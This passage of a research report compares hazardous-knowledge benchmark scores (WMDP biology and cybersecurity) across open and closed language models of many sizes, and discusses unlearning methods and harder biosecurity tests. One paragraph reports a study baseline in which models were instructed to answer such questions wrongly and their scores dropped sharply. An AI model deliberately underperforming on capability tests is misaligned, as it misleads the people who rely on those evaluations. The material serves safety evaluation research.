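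WMDP-Cyber scores also grow in a pattern similar to coding scores. On the Qwen team's private English tests, coding scores rise by 23 points per tenfold increase in parameters between 0.5 and 1.5 billion, 33 between 1.5 and 7 billion, 16 between 7 and 32 billion, and 4 above 32 billion. The WMDP-Cyber rates over the same ranges are 15, 18, 12 and 6, which rank in the same order. General knowledge scores on the private tests rise fastest between 0.5 and 1.5 billion, as WMDP-Bio scores do. This is weak support, because the peak in the WMDP-Cyber rates is within sampling error.

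Alternatively, Qwen 7B may simply be the more capable model. It scored 75.4% on MMLU-redux against 67.2% for Llama 3.1 8B, and led by 8 points on MMLU-Pro, a harder general test. On the ratio measure, Qwen's lead on WMDP-Cyber is a factor of 1.5, about the same as its factor of 1.6 on MMLU-redux. Its lead in biology is unusually small, at a factor of only 1.1.

A general advantage should also have appeared in WMDP's other subjects, and it didn't. In chemistry, Qwen 7B scored 50% and Llama 8B scored 53%, a difference well within the margin of error on 408 questions. In the Qwen team's results before chat training, the 7-billion model led Llama 3 8B, the predecessor of Llama 3.1 8B, by 17 points on the science and mathematics subjects of MMLU. Its lead over all subjects was under 8 points, so its lead outside science and mathematics must have been smaller still. Many science and mathematics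 questions require working something out. Qwen seems stronger at these and at technical material than at recalling facts, which would help it much more on WMDP-Cyber than on the textbook-style questions of WMDP-Bio.

Another possibility is that Qwen's training data included WMDP questions. WMDP had been public for months when Alibaba released these models, and the Qwen team gives no cutoff date for its general training text. The team filtered its training data for overlap with test questions, but WMDP is not among the tests it lists. But memorization would probably have raised the biology and chemistry scores too, and Qwen has no clear lead in either at 7 billion parameters.

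The evidence favors Qwen's technical training text over general ability or leaked questions as the explanation for its scores, but it does not show that code in particular is responsible. Documentation and tutorials also teach facts about computer systems, and the Qwen team raised the share of technology, science and academic text while cutting back on shopping, social media and entertainment pages. Any of these could help with questions that test recall.

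The mix of training data can matter as much as model size. Hui and colleagues tried several mixtures on a 7-billion-parameter coding model. It scored 42.8% on MMLU when trained on code alone and 62.9% when trained on 70% code, 20% general text and 10% mathematics.

### Common and rare facts

WMDP-Bio scores rise steeply up to 1.5 billion parameters and slowly afterwards, as they would if small models learned common facts and only larger ones learned rare facts. This explanation can't be tested with WMDP because nobody has measured how often the knowledge behind each question appears in training text. A study of medicines that also used Qwen 2.5 models came closer to testing it.

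In *LABEL*, Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026) compared three kinds of fact about drugs: the diseases a drug is approved to treat, the diseases doctors treat with it without formal approval (off-label use), and the conditions that make it dangerous to take. They drew 600 facts of each kind from a medical database and turned each into a question with five options, so guessing scores 20%. For each question, they wrote the start of a sentence about the drug and completed it with each option. They counted the option with the highest average probability per token as the model's answer.

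| Parameters (billions) | What a drug treats | Off-label use | When a drug must not be used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31.5% | 28.5% | 22.2% |
| 1.5 | 45.7% | 35.8% | 25.3% |
| 3 | 45.3% | 32.7% | 24.2% |
| 7 | 50.8% | 35.0% | 23.8% |
| 14 | 49.8% | 35.8% | 27.2% |

Each score has a margin of error of 3 to 4 points. Accuracy on questions about what a drug treats rose by 18 points, 14 of them between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and stopped rising at 7 billion. The 14-point gain is a rate of about 30 points per tenfold increase in parameters, close to the rate of 34 on WMDP-Bio between the same two models. Accuracy on questions about when a drug must not be used stayed near chance at every size. Its 5-point rise from the smallest model to the largest is about as much as sampling error could produce.

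Rayeed and colleagues link the difference to how often people write about each kind of fact. Among the 1,800 facts they tested, Wikipedia's article on the drug named the disease for 17% of approved uses, 10.5% of off-label uses and 7% of the conditions that rule a drug out. Accuracy was also highest for approved uses and lowest for conditions that rule a drug out. The 14-billion-parameter model answered 84% of the questions on approved uses correctly when Wikipedia named the fact and 43% when it didn't. For conditions that rule a drug out, those figures were 40% and 26%.

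The researchers also tested whether the models merely struggle with questions about danger. They gave three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, including Qwen 2.5 7B, a passage about the drug along with each question. When the passage named the right condition, accuracy rose by 14 points on questions about when a drug must not be used and by 11 points on questions about what it treats. The models could use the safety facts when given them, but seemed to lack the knowledge themselves.

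As small models get larger, they seem to gain common facts early but hardly any rare ones, at least up to 14 billion parameters. If WMDP-Bio consists mostly of widely published facts, its steep early climb would be expected. If the knowledge behind the withheld questions is also rarer in print, a small model's biology score would overstate how much of that knowledge the model has. The one direct check, on Zephyr-7B, suggests the opposite.

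The drug results are only an analogy for WMDP, for several reasons:

- **The tests differ.** Rayeed and colleagues used five options and compared the full text of each, while WMDP scores come from four options and a choice of letter. The percentages don't line up, and even the similar rates between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters could be a coincidence.
- **Frequency is not the whole story.** Even among facts that Wikipedia names, the 14-billion model did twice as well on approved uses as on conditions that rule a drug out. The researchers suspect that articles state a drug's uses at the start and bury its warnings in long lists. The second group also contains only 40 questions, so its 40% has a margin of about 15 points.
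- **The link to training text is a correlation.** Alibaba has not released the text it trained on, so Wikipedia stands in for it. Rayeed and colleagues say that they have not established the cause.
- **Much of WMDP-Cyber does not test recall.** A model that reads a piece of code it has never seen needs a skill, and how often a fact appears in print says little about how early a model acquires one.

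## Phi, Gemma and newer small models

Microsoft's Phi and Google's Gemma families each come in only a few sizes, and their developers changed the training between releases, so neither offers a size series like those of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. Their WMDP scores have to be gathered from papers on unlearning, which report a model's score before trying to lower it. The largest collection dates from 2024 and covers models that their developers have since replaced. It can still help show whether Phi's unusual training text left it with less hazardous knowledge, and whether models of a fixed size score higher with each generation.

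### A survey of open models from 2024

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts*, proposed a method that leaves a model's parameters unchanged. A separate program detects questions on a forbidden subject and scrambles the numbers that represent the question before the model processes them. To show that the method works at any size, the team tested it on 100 open models with 0.5 to 236 billion parameters. They also reported each model's scores without the scrambling, which are ordinary WMDP results. Of the 78 general-purpose models, 43 have about 1 to 10 billion parameters.

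Liu and colleagues report multiple-choice accuracy, as Li and colleagues did, and list WMDP among the tasks they score by likelihood, using the model's raw output numbers. They used the current release of the chemistry questions, which has 408, rather than the first release, which had 412. Phi-2 scored 42.4% in chemistry, which is 173 right answers out of 408, and no whole number of right answers out of 412 rounds to 42.4%.

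The table lists the survey's Phi, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen 1.5 models in the small range. The last column, which the paper calls utility, is the average of eleven general benchmarks, not an MMLU score.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | WMDP-Bio | WMDP-Cyber | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 1.3 | 52.8% | 32.8% | 56.0 |
| Phi-2 | 2.7 | 60.3% | 37.6% | 61.4 |
| Phi-3-mini (4k) | 3.8 | 67.8% | 45.2% | 62.2 |
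| Phi-3-mini (128k) | 3.8 | 64.1% | 40.5% | 62.3 |
| Phi-3-small (8k) | 7 | 73.4% | 44.6% | 69.4 |
| Phi-3-small (128k) | 7 | 70.1% | 44.5% | 66.6 |
| Gemma 2B | 2.5 | 46.5% | 34.7% | 52.5 |
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 2.5 | 48.8% | 35.3% | 54.3 |
| Gemma 7B | 8.5 | 56.1% | 38.0% | 58.8 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 8.5 | 66.4% | 40.6% | 61.4 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7 | 63.0% | 40.2% | 60.7 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 7 | 65.6% | 42.6% | 62.7 |
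| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 7 | 67.6% | 41.6% | 64.5 |
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 1.8 | 45.2% | 34.9% | 50.0 |
| Qwen 1.5 4B | 4 | 59.1% | 37.9% | 53.1 |
| Qwen 1.5 7B | 7 | 62.1% | 42.3% | 59.1 |

The labels 4k, 8k and 128k give how many thousands of tokens each version of Phi-3 can take in at once. Sampling error on the difference between two models is about 4 points in biology and 3 in cybersecurity. The other 27 small models scored 48–73% in biology and 32–48% in cybersecurity.

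### Did textbook-style training lower Phi's scores?

Microsoft built the Phi models on the idea that a small model learns more from a modest amount of clear, instructive text than from a mass of ordinary web pages. For Phi-1.5, Microsoft used a larger language model to write textbook-style passages on science, daily life and common-sense reasoning. It added web pages selected for educational value for Phi-2, and combined heavily filtered web text with more synthetic text for Phi-3. Microsoft's technical report on Phi-3 gives a football result as an example of what the filtering removes, since it may be worth including in a very large model's training data but would take up capacity that a small model could use better.

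In the survey, Phi models generally scored higher in biology than other models of similar size, although they should know less about weapons and attacks if filtering football results out of their training data also removed rare facts. Phi-1.5 scored 52.8% in biology, while four chat models with slightly more parameters (two from Stability AI, one each from Alibaba and Shanghai AI Laboratory) scored between 45.2% and 50.4%. Phi-2 beat both versions of Gemma 2B, which is nearly the same size, by 12 to 14 points. Phi-3-small (8k) had the highest biology score of all 43 small models. In cybersecurity, Phi-1.5 scored about the same as models of similar size, and Phi-3-mini (4k) scored 7 points higher than the 4-billion-parameter Qwen 1.5 model.

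Phi compares less favorably with models of similar general ability. The next table compares each Phi model's WMDP scores with the average for every other small general-purpose model in the survey whose utility is within one point of its own. Most of the matched models have about 7 billion parameters. Phi-3-small (8k) has no match because its utility is well above that of every other small model.

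| Model | Matched models | Phi's lead in biology (points) | Phi's lead in cybersecurity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 6 | −2 | −4 |
| Phi-2 | 5 | −4 | −5 |
| Phi-3-mini (4k) | 9 | +2 | +1 |
| Phi-3-mini (128k) | 9 | −2 | −3 |
| Phi-3-small (128k) | 3 | +2 | −1 |

Phi-2 has the clearest shortfall, scoring lower than each of its five matched models on both tests. The Phi-3 models have no consistent shortfall, and their matched models vary so widely (those for Phi-3-mini score from 60% to 73% in biology) that a gap of 2 points means little.

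Whether Phi's hazardous-knowledge scores are low for its general ability also depends on which general test is used. Liu and colleagues scored the same models on a few MMLU subjects. Phi-3-mini (4k) and Starling 7B, a chat model with nearly twice as many parameters, score about the same on WMDP, with 67.8% each in biology and 45.2% and 44.6% respectively in cybersecurity. Starling scores 4 points higher on utility, but Phi-3-mini scored 76.9% in MMLU economics against Starling's 63.7%, 54.3% against 43.8% in physics, and 53.1% against 51.1% in law. Phi's hazardous-knowledge scores are therefore low relative to its economics and physics scores, but slightly high relative to its utility.

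Yi-1.5 9B shows the same pattern as Phi, scoring 81.5% in economics and 66.5% on WMDP-Bio. Families other than Phi seem to do better in school subjects than on WMDP-Bio too, so it is hard to attribute Phi's gap to its training text.

One likely reason Phi scores well on biology is that many of the answers could plausibly come from a textbook. Epoch AI described WMDP's questions as textbook-like, and filtering out trivia would leave most published biology in the training data. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) offer indirect support in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*. Inspired by the first Phi model's training data, they gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, only the name of a field and had it write thousands of textbook chapters, which they used as the target for unlearning. With Li and colleagues' unlearning method, the biosecurity chapters cut Mistral 7B v0.3's WMDP-Bio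 score from 67.5% to 30.9%, the same reduction as the text collected by WMDP's experts.

Synthetic textbooks therefore cover much the same topics as the questions, at least for that model. Unlearning with the same chapters worked much less well on Llama 3 8B, which still scored 49.2%, compared with 27.8% with the experts' text. Unlearning can also damage a model's knowledge of a whole subject without touching the particular facts in a text, so the experiment is better evidence that the textbooks share topics with the questions than that they contain the answers.

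There is little evidence that textbook-style training makes small models safer as measured by WMDP. The older Phi models score a few points lower than their general ability predicts, and Phi-3 closed most of that gap.

### How much chat training moves a score

All the models in the survey's main table are finished or nearly finished chat models, and the last stage of training greatly affects their scores. The survey includes four chat versions of Gemma 7B, two from Google and two from other teams that started from Google's parameters. The scores come from likelihood scoring.

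| Chat version | WMDP-Bio | WMDP-Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, Google's first version | 56.1% | 38.0% |
| Zephyr 7B Gemma | 60.3% | 41.2% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B, Google's update | 66.4% | 40.6% |
| OpenChat 3.5 Gemma | 69.0% | 45.9% |

The biology scores differ by 13 points, about as much as Llama 3 gained from a fivefold increase in size below 8 billion parameters. Chat training uses far less text than the main training run, so it probably didn't teach any of these models that much biology. The versions more likely differ in how reliably they choose the correct answer letter when they have the relevant knowledge. The half-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model showed the same weakness, though it is many times smaller than Gemma 7B.

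An instruction in the prompt can have an even larger effect. As a baseline for their own method, Liu and colleagues told each model that it knew nothing about the subject and should answer such questions wrongly. Biology scores fell from 65.6% to 24.0% for Mistral 7B v0.2 and from 67.8% to 34.1% for Phi-3-mini (4k), but only from 56.1% to 54.5% for Google's first Gemma 7B. Because the instruction changed no parameters, a low score on a small chat model is weaker evidence of missing knowledge than Li and colleagues take it to be. For an open-weight model, the highest score among its chat versions is the better estimate of the knowledge it contains.

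Further training on a specialist subject had less effect on scores than one might expect. The survey includes 22 models that their developers trained further on biology, chemistry or code. The table compares five coding models with the general chat model of the same family and size, again using likelihood scoring.

| Coding model | WMDP-Cyber | General model | WMDP-Cyber | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
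| CodeGemma 7B | 43.4% | Gemma 7B | 38.0% | +5.4 |
| CodeGemma 1.1 7B | 42.0% | Gemma 1.1 7B | 40.6% | +1.4 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 38.0% | Llama 2 7B | 35.1% | +2.9 |
| DeepSeek Coder 7B v1.5 | 41.3% | DeepSeek LLM 7B | 40.5% | +0.8 |
| CodeQwen 1.5 7B | 40.9% | Qwen 1.5 7B | 42.3% | −1.4 |

Only the first difference exceeds sampling error, and it involves the chat version of Gemma, whose score seems to understate its knowledge. This weakens the idea that code alone explains Qwen 2.5's lead over Llama 3 in cybersecurity, but doesn't rule it out, because heavy training on code can reduce a model's other knowledge. CodeQwen's utility, for example, is 12 points below that of Qwen 1.5 7B.

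The results in biology are similar. BioMistral, which was trained further on medical text, scored 64.9%, about 2 points above Mistral 7B v0.1. The medical version of Llama 3 8B scored about 4 points below Meta's chat model.

### Gemma 2 and a review of the cybersecurity questions

Google's Gemma 2 9B scored 58% on WMDP-Cyber in Easley and Farquhar's *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2025). This was before they applied their training method, which changes how a model represents a dangerous request. The best of the 78 general models in the 2024 survey, Qwen 1.5 110B, scored 54.6%, and Dombrowski and colleagues measured 46% for Llama 3.1 8B.

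Part of the lead may come from the scoring. Easley and Farquhar used a variant of likelihood scoring in which they asked the model to reply with only a letter, gave no worked examples, and added together the model's scores for different ways of writing the same letter, such as "A" and "a". If a model gives 30% to "B", 20% to "A", 15% to "a" and 2% to "b", counting only capitals records B, while adding the forms together records A, by 35% to 32%. They saw this change the top answer many times, but they don't report how much it changed the total. They also don't give a starting score for Llama 3.1 8B, their other test model, which would have shown how their figures compare with Dombrowski and colleagues'. Gemma 2 9B is probably strong in cybersecurity for its size, but the margin is uncertain.

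The same paper contains the only check in these studies of what WMDP-Cyber's questions measure. Easley and Farquhar needed to know how low a score good unlearning should produce, so they had people rate a sample of 128 questions. The raters judged that 20 of them, on everyday command-line tools and similar computing basics, did not test dangerous knowledge. A model that had forgotten only the dangerous material should still be able to answer those 20.

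The researchers worked out a target range from this:

1. On the 108 dangerous questions, a model that has forgotten the material guesses and gets 25% right.
2. On the 20 harmless ones, it keeps at least its original accuracy of 58%. The overall score is then (0.25 × 108 + 0.58 × 20) ÷ 128, or about 30%.
3. If it gets all 20 harmless questions right, which is plausible because they tend to be easy, the score is (0.25 × 108 + 20) ÷ 128, or about 37%.

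By the same calculation, a model that never learned the dangerous material could score up to 37% on WMDP-Cyber from general computing knowledge and luck. Ten of the survey's 43 small models scored below that, including Phi-1.5, both versions of Gemma 2B and the 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen 1.5. Llama 3.2 1B also did, at 36%. These scores are above chance by more than sampling error can explain, but they are not evidence of hazardous knowledge.

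The effect is smaller for stronger models. If Gemma 2 9B answered every harmless question correctly, its score on the rest would be about 50% instead of 58%.

Twenty questions out of 128 gives only a rough estimate. The true share could be anywhere from 9% to 22%, or about 190 to 440 of the 1,987 questions, which would put the 37% limit between about 32% and 41%. The estimate also depends on the raters' criteria. Li and colleagues deliberately wrote questions that are a step away from directly usable instructions, and other raters might count a basic tool as part of an attacker's training. None of these papers includes a similar review of WMDP-Bio, so the biology scores have no matching correction.

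### Models released since

Zhu and colleagues report that Mistral 7B v0.3 has a multiple-choice accuracy of 67.5% on WMDP-Bio and 41.5% on WMDP-Cyber. They also report a score of 59.6% on the full MMLU. The two WMDP scores are within 0.1 points of the survey's, which suggests that both teams scored the model in the same way. The results for Llama 3 8B agree less closely, with Zhu and colleagues' biology score about 2 points below the survey's.

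The papers by Liu, Zhu and Easley and their colleagues have no WMDP score for Gemma 3 or its successors, Phi-4-mini, Qwen 3 or its successors, or Mistral's newer small models. They also have no biology score for Gemma 2 9B, and Easley and Farquhar tested Gemma 2 2B only on defenses against attacks. Others may have run these tests. *Unlearning What Matters* (Wu and Zhou, 2026) is the most likely place to find a Qwen 3 score, because it tried unlearning methods on Phi-1.5, Llama 2 7B and Qwen3-8B, with WMDP as one of its two tests.

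### Does a fixed size score higher with each generation?

In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) measured how quickly the model size needed for a given general score has fallen. He took results for more than 5,000 open models from Hugging Face's public leaderboard and averaged each model's scores on six tests, which cover instruction following, mathematics, science and reasoning and include MMLU-Pro. For each date, he took the models that beat a chosen average and recorded the size that a quarter of them fell below. The size needed for an average of 35% dropped about tenfold in a year, and the trend looked similar for each test alone.

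This method's results depend on what people upload as well as what developers achieve. If thousands of hobbyists post modified copies of one good small model, the lower quarter of the size range drops even though nobody has built a better model. Puri also warns that developers may have tuned models to do well on popular benchmarks. WMDP is not among his six tests, so his result doesn't directly measure hazardous knowledge.

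Qwen provides a more direct comparison, because Alibaba released versions 1.5 and 2.5 about seven months apart at several matching sizes. The scores come from two research teams, both using likelihood scoring. Their scores seem comparable, since Liu and colleagues' results for Llama 3 8B and Dombrowski and colleagues' for Llama 3.1 8B differ by less than 2 points on each test. In the table, the gain is Qwen 2.5's lead over the Qwen 1.5 model nearest in size. The last two columns give the estimated size at which a Qwen 1.5 model would match the newer one, based on linear interpolation between the Qwen 1.5 scores.

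| Qwen 2.5 size (billions) | Gain in biology (points) | Gain in cybersecurity (points) | Qwen 1.5 size that matches in biology (billions) | Qwen 1.5 size that matches in cybersecurity (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 2 to 3 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 1.5 | 22 | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| 7 | 13 | 11 | 28 | 92 |

The newer models match older ones about 3 to 13 times larger. Puri's pace, a tenfold fall in a year, is equivalent to a nearly fourfold fall in seven months, so most of these ratios are at or above it. The estimates are rough. The 13-fold figure depends on the nearly flat top of the Qwen 1.5 curve in cybersecurity, and sampling error alone could put it anywhere from about 6 to more than 16. The 22-point gain in biology may also be too large, because the 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen 1.5 model scored only 2 points more than the half-billion-parameter version, and its score probably understates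 its knowledge.

In other model families, newer versions did not always score much higher. In the survey, Llama 2 7B scored 55.0% in biology, and Llama 3 8B scored 18 points higher. Between v0.1 and v0.3, which Mistral AI released about eight months apart, Mistral 7B gained under 5 points in biology and 1.4 in cybersecurity, the latter within sampling error. Between Yi and Yi-1.5, 01.AI's 6-billion-parameter model fell from 65.0% to 62.5% in biology and stayed at about 44% in cybersecurity. The large gains came from Meta and Alibaba, which trained their new models from scratch, in Meta's case on much more text.

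Where the trend holds, a policy that exempts models under some parameter count based on one year's scores could be out of date the next year. On WMDP-Cyber, Gemma 2 9B already scores 58%, close to Llama 3.1 405B's 62%.

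## The top of the scale: models above 100 billion parameters

Since Llama 3.1 405B came out in 2024, the best models have improved far more in cybersecurity than in biology. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reports 90.0% on WMDP-Bio and 90.1% on WMDP-Cyber for a model released in August 2026, compared with 85% and 62% for Llama 3.1 405B. Measured against the newer model, small models look nearly as close as before in biology but much further behind in cybersecurity. Both impressions may mislead, because biology scores have little room left to rise and developers score their largest models differently from their small ones.

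### Large open-weight models

Many of the largest models now use a mixture-of-experts design, in which a routing step sends each token through only a few of the network's many blocks, called experts. These models have a total parameter count, which covers everything in the download, and an active count, which covers only the parameters that process a given token. The active count largely determines how much compute the model needs to run. The total is probably the better guide to how many facts the model can hold, since any expert can store them.

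Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares three such models, all from 2025, with Code World Model (CWM), Meta's open-weight model for writing and analyzing code. Meta ran all four through the same tests to find out whether releasing CWM would add to the risk from models that anyone could already download. The table shows accuracy with Meta's 95% intervals.

| Model | Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) | WMDP-Bio | WMDP-Cyber |
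|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | about 400 | 17 | 86.4% ± 1.8 | 70.5% ± 2.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | about 120 | about 5 | 86.3% ± 1.9 | 61.4% ± 2.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder (Alibaba) | 480 | 35 | 83.2% ± 2.0 | 69.0% ± 2.1 |
| Code World Model (Meta) | 32 | 32 | 78.1% ± 2.3 | 63.6% ± 2.2 |

Size does not predict how the three largest models rank. The OpenAI model has a quarter of Qwen3-Coder's parameters and scores 3 points higher in biology, but 8 points lower in cybersecurity. In biology, none of the three is clearly ahead of Llama 3.1 405B or Qwen 2.5 72B, which scored 85% and 84% about a year earlier. In cybersecurity, Maverick and Qwen3-Coder lead those two older models by 6 to 9 points.

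CWM has well under 100 billion parameters, and its natural comparison is Qwen 2.5 32B, which scored 81% in biology and 61% in cybersecurity. The differences between the two models' scores are within sampling error in both subjects. CWM is newer and specializes in code, but it showed no clear advantage on WMDP-Cyber. Similarly, the coding models in the 2024 survey rarely beat the general models they came from.

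### Closed models and private tests

xAI is unusual in publishing WMDP scores for a whole series of closed models. The scores below come from xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) and the Grok 4.6 card, which also supplies the cybersecurity score for Grok 4.5. xAI switched off its safeguards for these tests.

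| Model | Date of card | WMDP-Bio | WMDP-Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | 87% | 79% |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | November 2025 | 87% | 84% |
| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | 91% | 91% |
| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | 90.9% | 83.2% |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 90.0% | 90.1% |

The company describes Grok 4.5 and 4.6 as part of a "1.5T-scale" family, or roughly 1,500 billion parameters. It gives no size for the earlier three.

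xAI lists a human baseline of 61%, taken from earlier research, alongside its WMDP-Bio scores. Llama 3.2 3B (66%) and Qwen 2.5 1.5B (67%) both exceed that baseline, so exceeding it doesn't distinguish a frontier model from one that runs on a phone. xAI cautions that such baselines probably understate how well experts would do on questions in their own specialty. WMDP-Bio covers several specialties, which favors a model with a little knowledge of each.

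Other developers rely on different tests. A system card for one of Anthropic's Claude models has headings for ten biology evaluations, including long-form virology tasks and a trial of how much the model helps people, but none for WMDP. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, uses four other tests of biological knowledge and reports WMDP scores only for chemistry, ranging from 58.6% to 78.2%. Meta combines WMDP with private tests that it developed with outside experts.

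Private tests have two advantages. They can come closer to dangerous material, and a model is unlikely to have seen the answers in training. But outsiders can't run them on a small model, so the newest closed models on the WMDP scale all come from one company, which tested them itself.

### How much the ceiling hides

The three Grok models of 2026 scored between 90.0% and 91% on WMDP-Bio. The margin of error on the difference between two scores near 90% is about 2.3 points, so the test can't rank these models. It can distinguish them from Grok 4, which scored 87%, but only narrowly.

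Replacing Llama 3.1 405B with Grok 4.6 as the larger model changes the above-chance shares as follows.

| Small model | Biology, against Llama 3.1 405B | Biology, against Grok 4.6 | Cybersecurity, against Llama 3.1 405B | Cybersecurity, against Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 53% | 49% | 30% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80% | 74% | 57% | 32% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83% | 77% | 76% | 43% |

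Llama 3.1 8B's share in biology fell only 6 points over two years of frontier progress. It cannot fall below 64%, its share against a perfect score, however much more biology future models know. The share measures how much of this test the small model can do, and it no longer responds to progress at the frontier.

Questions with wrong official answers could lower the ceiling further, because a model that knows the subject will usually miss them. Grok 4.5 scored 90.9%, so at most about 9% of the questions, or some 116 of 1,273, could be faulty in this way. That limit doesn't hold if the model learned the wrong answers from the test itself, which is possible because WMDP has been public since 2024 and Grok 4.5's main training data run to January 2026.

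If 5% of the official answers were wrong, the practical maximum would be about 95%, Grok 4.6 would be 5 points from it instead of 10, and Llama 3.1 8B's share could never fall below about 69%. xAI publishes only totals, so readers can't tell whether the missed questions are faulty or merely obscure. Experts could find out by rechecking the questions on which several strong models agree on the same "wrong" option.

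Open-weight models have more room to improve in cybersecurity, where their best score in Meta's comparison is 70.5%, but xAI's best models have little room left. From Llama 3.1 405B to Grok 4.6, the score rises about 49 points per tenfold increase in parameters, compared with about 9 within the Llama 3 family above 8 billion parameters, so the jump is too large for size to explain. Possible causes include better training on code, written reasoning, and exposure to the questions. Being able to run code would also help, but xAI doesn't state whether Grok could do so during this test.

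The xAI scores also vary. Grok 4.5 scored 8 points below Grok 4.20 and 7 below Grok 4.6, gaps several times larger than sampling error would produce. Grok 4.5 began a new model family, which may explain the drop, or xAI may have changed its set-up between model cards. Using Grok 4.5 as the larger model would raise Llama 3.1 8B's cybersecurity share from 32% to 36%.

A high cybersecurity score is also weak evidence of hacking ability. xAI notes that few cybersecurity topics are useful only to attackers, which fits Easley and Farquhar's finding that some WMDP-Cyber questions cover ordinary computing. In Meta's tests, Maverick had the highest WMDP-Cyber score of the four models but solved the fewest of Cybench's 40 hacking-competition tasks. It solved 7, while gpt-oss-120b, which had the lowest WMDP-Cyber score, solved 11. The four-task gap could be due to chance, but the results don't support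 the WMDP ranking.

### The same models on harder biology tests

Meta ran its four models on harder biology tests too, so their results show what a near-tie on WMDP-Bio can conceal. Three of the tests come from the biosecurity organization SecureBio, which developed the first with the Center for AI Safety:

- The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) covers troubleshooting in virology laboratories. Meta used its 101 text-only questions.
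- The Human Pathogens Capabilities Test (HPCT) has 100 questions on practical work with pathogens that concern biosecurity experts.
- The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) has 200 questions on routine laboratory work.

These questions can have several correct options, and a model earns credit only for choosing all of them and no others. Reflection AI, which used the same three tests, describes four to ten options per question. With four options there are 15 possible selections, so a random guess succeeds about 7% of the time, and with ten options it almost never does. Random guessing therefore scores far below the 25% it gets on WMDP. Meta also used BioLP-Bench, in which a model must find the mistake in a laboratory protocol and describe it in writing, and another model grades the answer.

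| Test | Human experts | Llama 4 Maverick | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-Coder | CWM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 22% | 27.3% ± 7.4 | 40.7% ± 8.3 | 25.7% ± 8.0 | 23.8% ± 6.2 |
| HPCT | 31% | 39.4% ± 8.6 | 48.1% ± 8.8 | 33.2% ± 8.7 | 31.2% ± 7.8 |
| MBCT | 33% | 41.8% ± 6.7 | 47.4% ± 6.2 | 38.5% ± 6.8 | 32.7% ± 5.8 |
| BioLP-Bench | 38% | 15.9% ± 2.6 | 25.0% ± 3.1 | 12.5% ± 2.3 | 17.7% ± 2.7 |

The expert figure for BioLP-Bench comes from xAI's cards and the others from Meta's report.

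Maverick and gpt-oss-120b differ by 0.1 points on WMDP-Bio, but gpt-oss-120b leads on all the harder tests by 6 to 13 points. Its leads on VCT and BioLP-Bench are larger than sampling error, while those on HPCT and MBCT are within it. The two models' intervals for VCT overlap slightly, but the gap still exceeds sampling error because the margin of error on a difference is smaller than the sum of the two models' margins.

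The gap between a weaker and a stronger model is also wider on harder tests. On WMDP-Bio, CWM's margin over chance is 87% of gpt-oss-120b's. On the four harder tests, where chance is close to zero, CWM's score is between 58% and 71% of gpt-oss-120b's. Each of those four ratios is uncertain by 14 to 20 points, but all are below 87%. If the gap widens in the same way for smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B, whose margin over chance in biology is 74% of Grok 4.6's, is further behind on practical laboratory questions than that figure suggests.

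That is still an inference, since the smallest model in Meta's comparison is CWM, which has 32 billion parameters. Meta classes the three SecureBio tests as private, so researchers can't simply download them and test a small model as they can with WMDP.

The harder tests also do not always rank the models in the same order as WMDP-Bio. CWM trailed Qwen3-Coder by 5 points on WMDP-Bio but beat it by 5 on BioLP-Bench, more than sampling error would explain. Both gpt-oss-120b and CWM were trained to write out their reasoning before answering, which may help more with finding a mistake in a protocol than with recalling a fact. A small model with the same kind of training could do better on these tests than its WMDP-Bio score suggests.

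Newer models still have plenty of room to improve on these tests. Among the 13 open models that Reflection AI tested, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, had the best VCT score, at 56.4%. Beam scored 52%, and human experts scored 21.1%. Reflection AI used a later release of the test with 107 text questions, so the comparison with Meta's scores is approximate, but six extra questions are unlikely to explain a rise of about 16 points in the best open score. Between Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6, xAI's WMDP-Bio score moved by less than a point, but accuracy on practical questions from LAB-Bench, a public set of biology research tasks, rose from 71.1% to 80.7%, and accuracy on an open-ended protocol test fell from 87.0% to 79.6%.

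### What scoring differences can do

The small models' scores in the earlier sections come mostly from likelihood scoring. Meta instead let its models write an answer of up to 65,536 tokens and then extracted the chosen letter. Working through a problem before answering should help most on WMDP-Cyber's code-reading questions.

The size of that gain affects the comparison with Grok. If written reasoning added, for example, 5 points to Llama 3.1 8B's cybersecurity score, Llama's share of Grok 4.6's margin would rise from 32% to 40%. The same gain in biology would raise its share from 74% to 82%. Scoring one small model with and without written reasoning would replace the assumed 5 points with a measurement.

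The chemistry results are a hint that likelihood scoring can understate a reasoning model's knowledge. Reflection AI used this method for WMDP-Chem, and Beam scored 62.4%, below the 65 to 67% that Dombrowski and colleagues measured, also by likelihood, for Meta's two 70-billion-parameter Llama models. Yet Beam has seven times as many parameters, and its VCT score is more than double the expert score. Beam may still know less chemistry, since developers choose their training text differently, but having to pick a letter may also lower its score.

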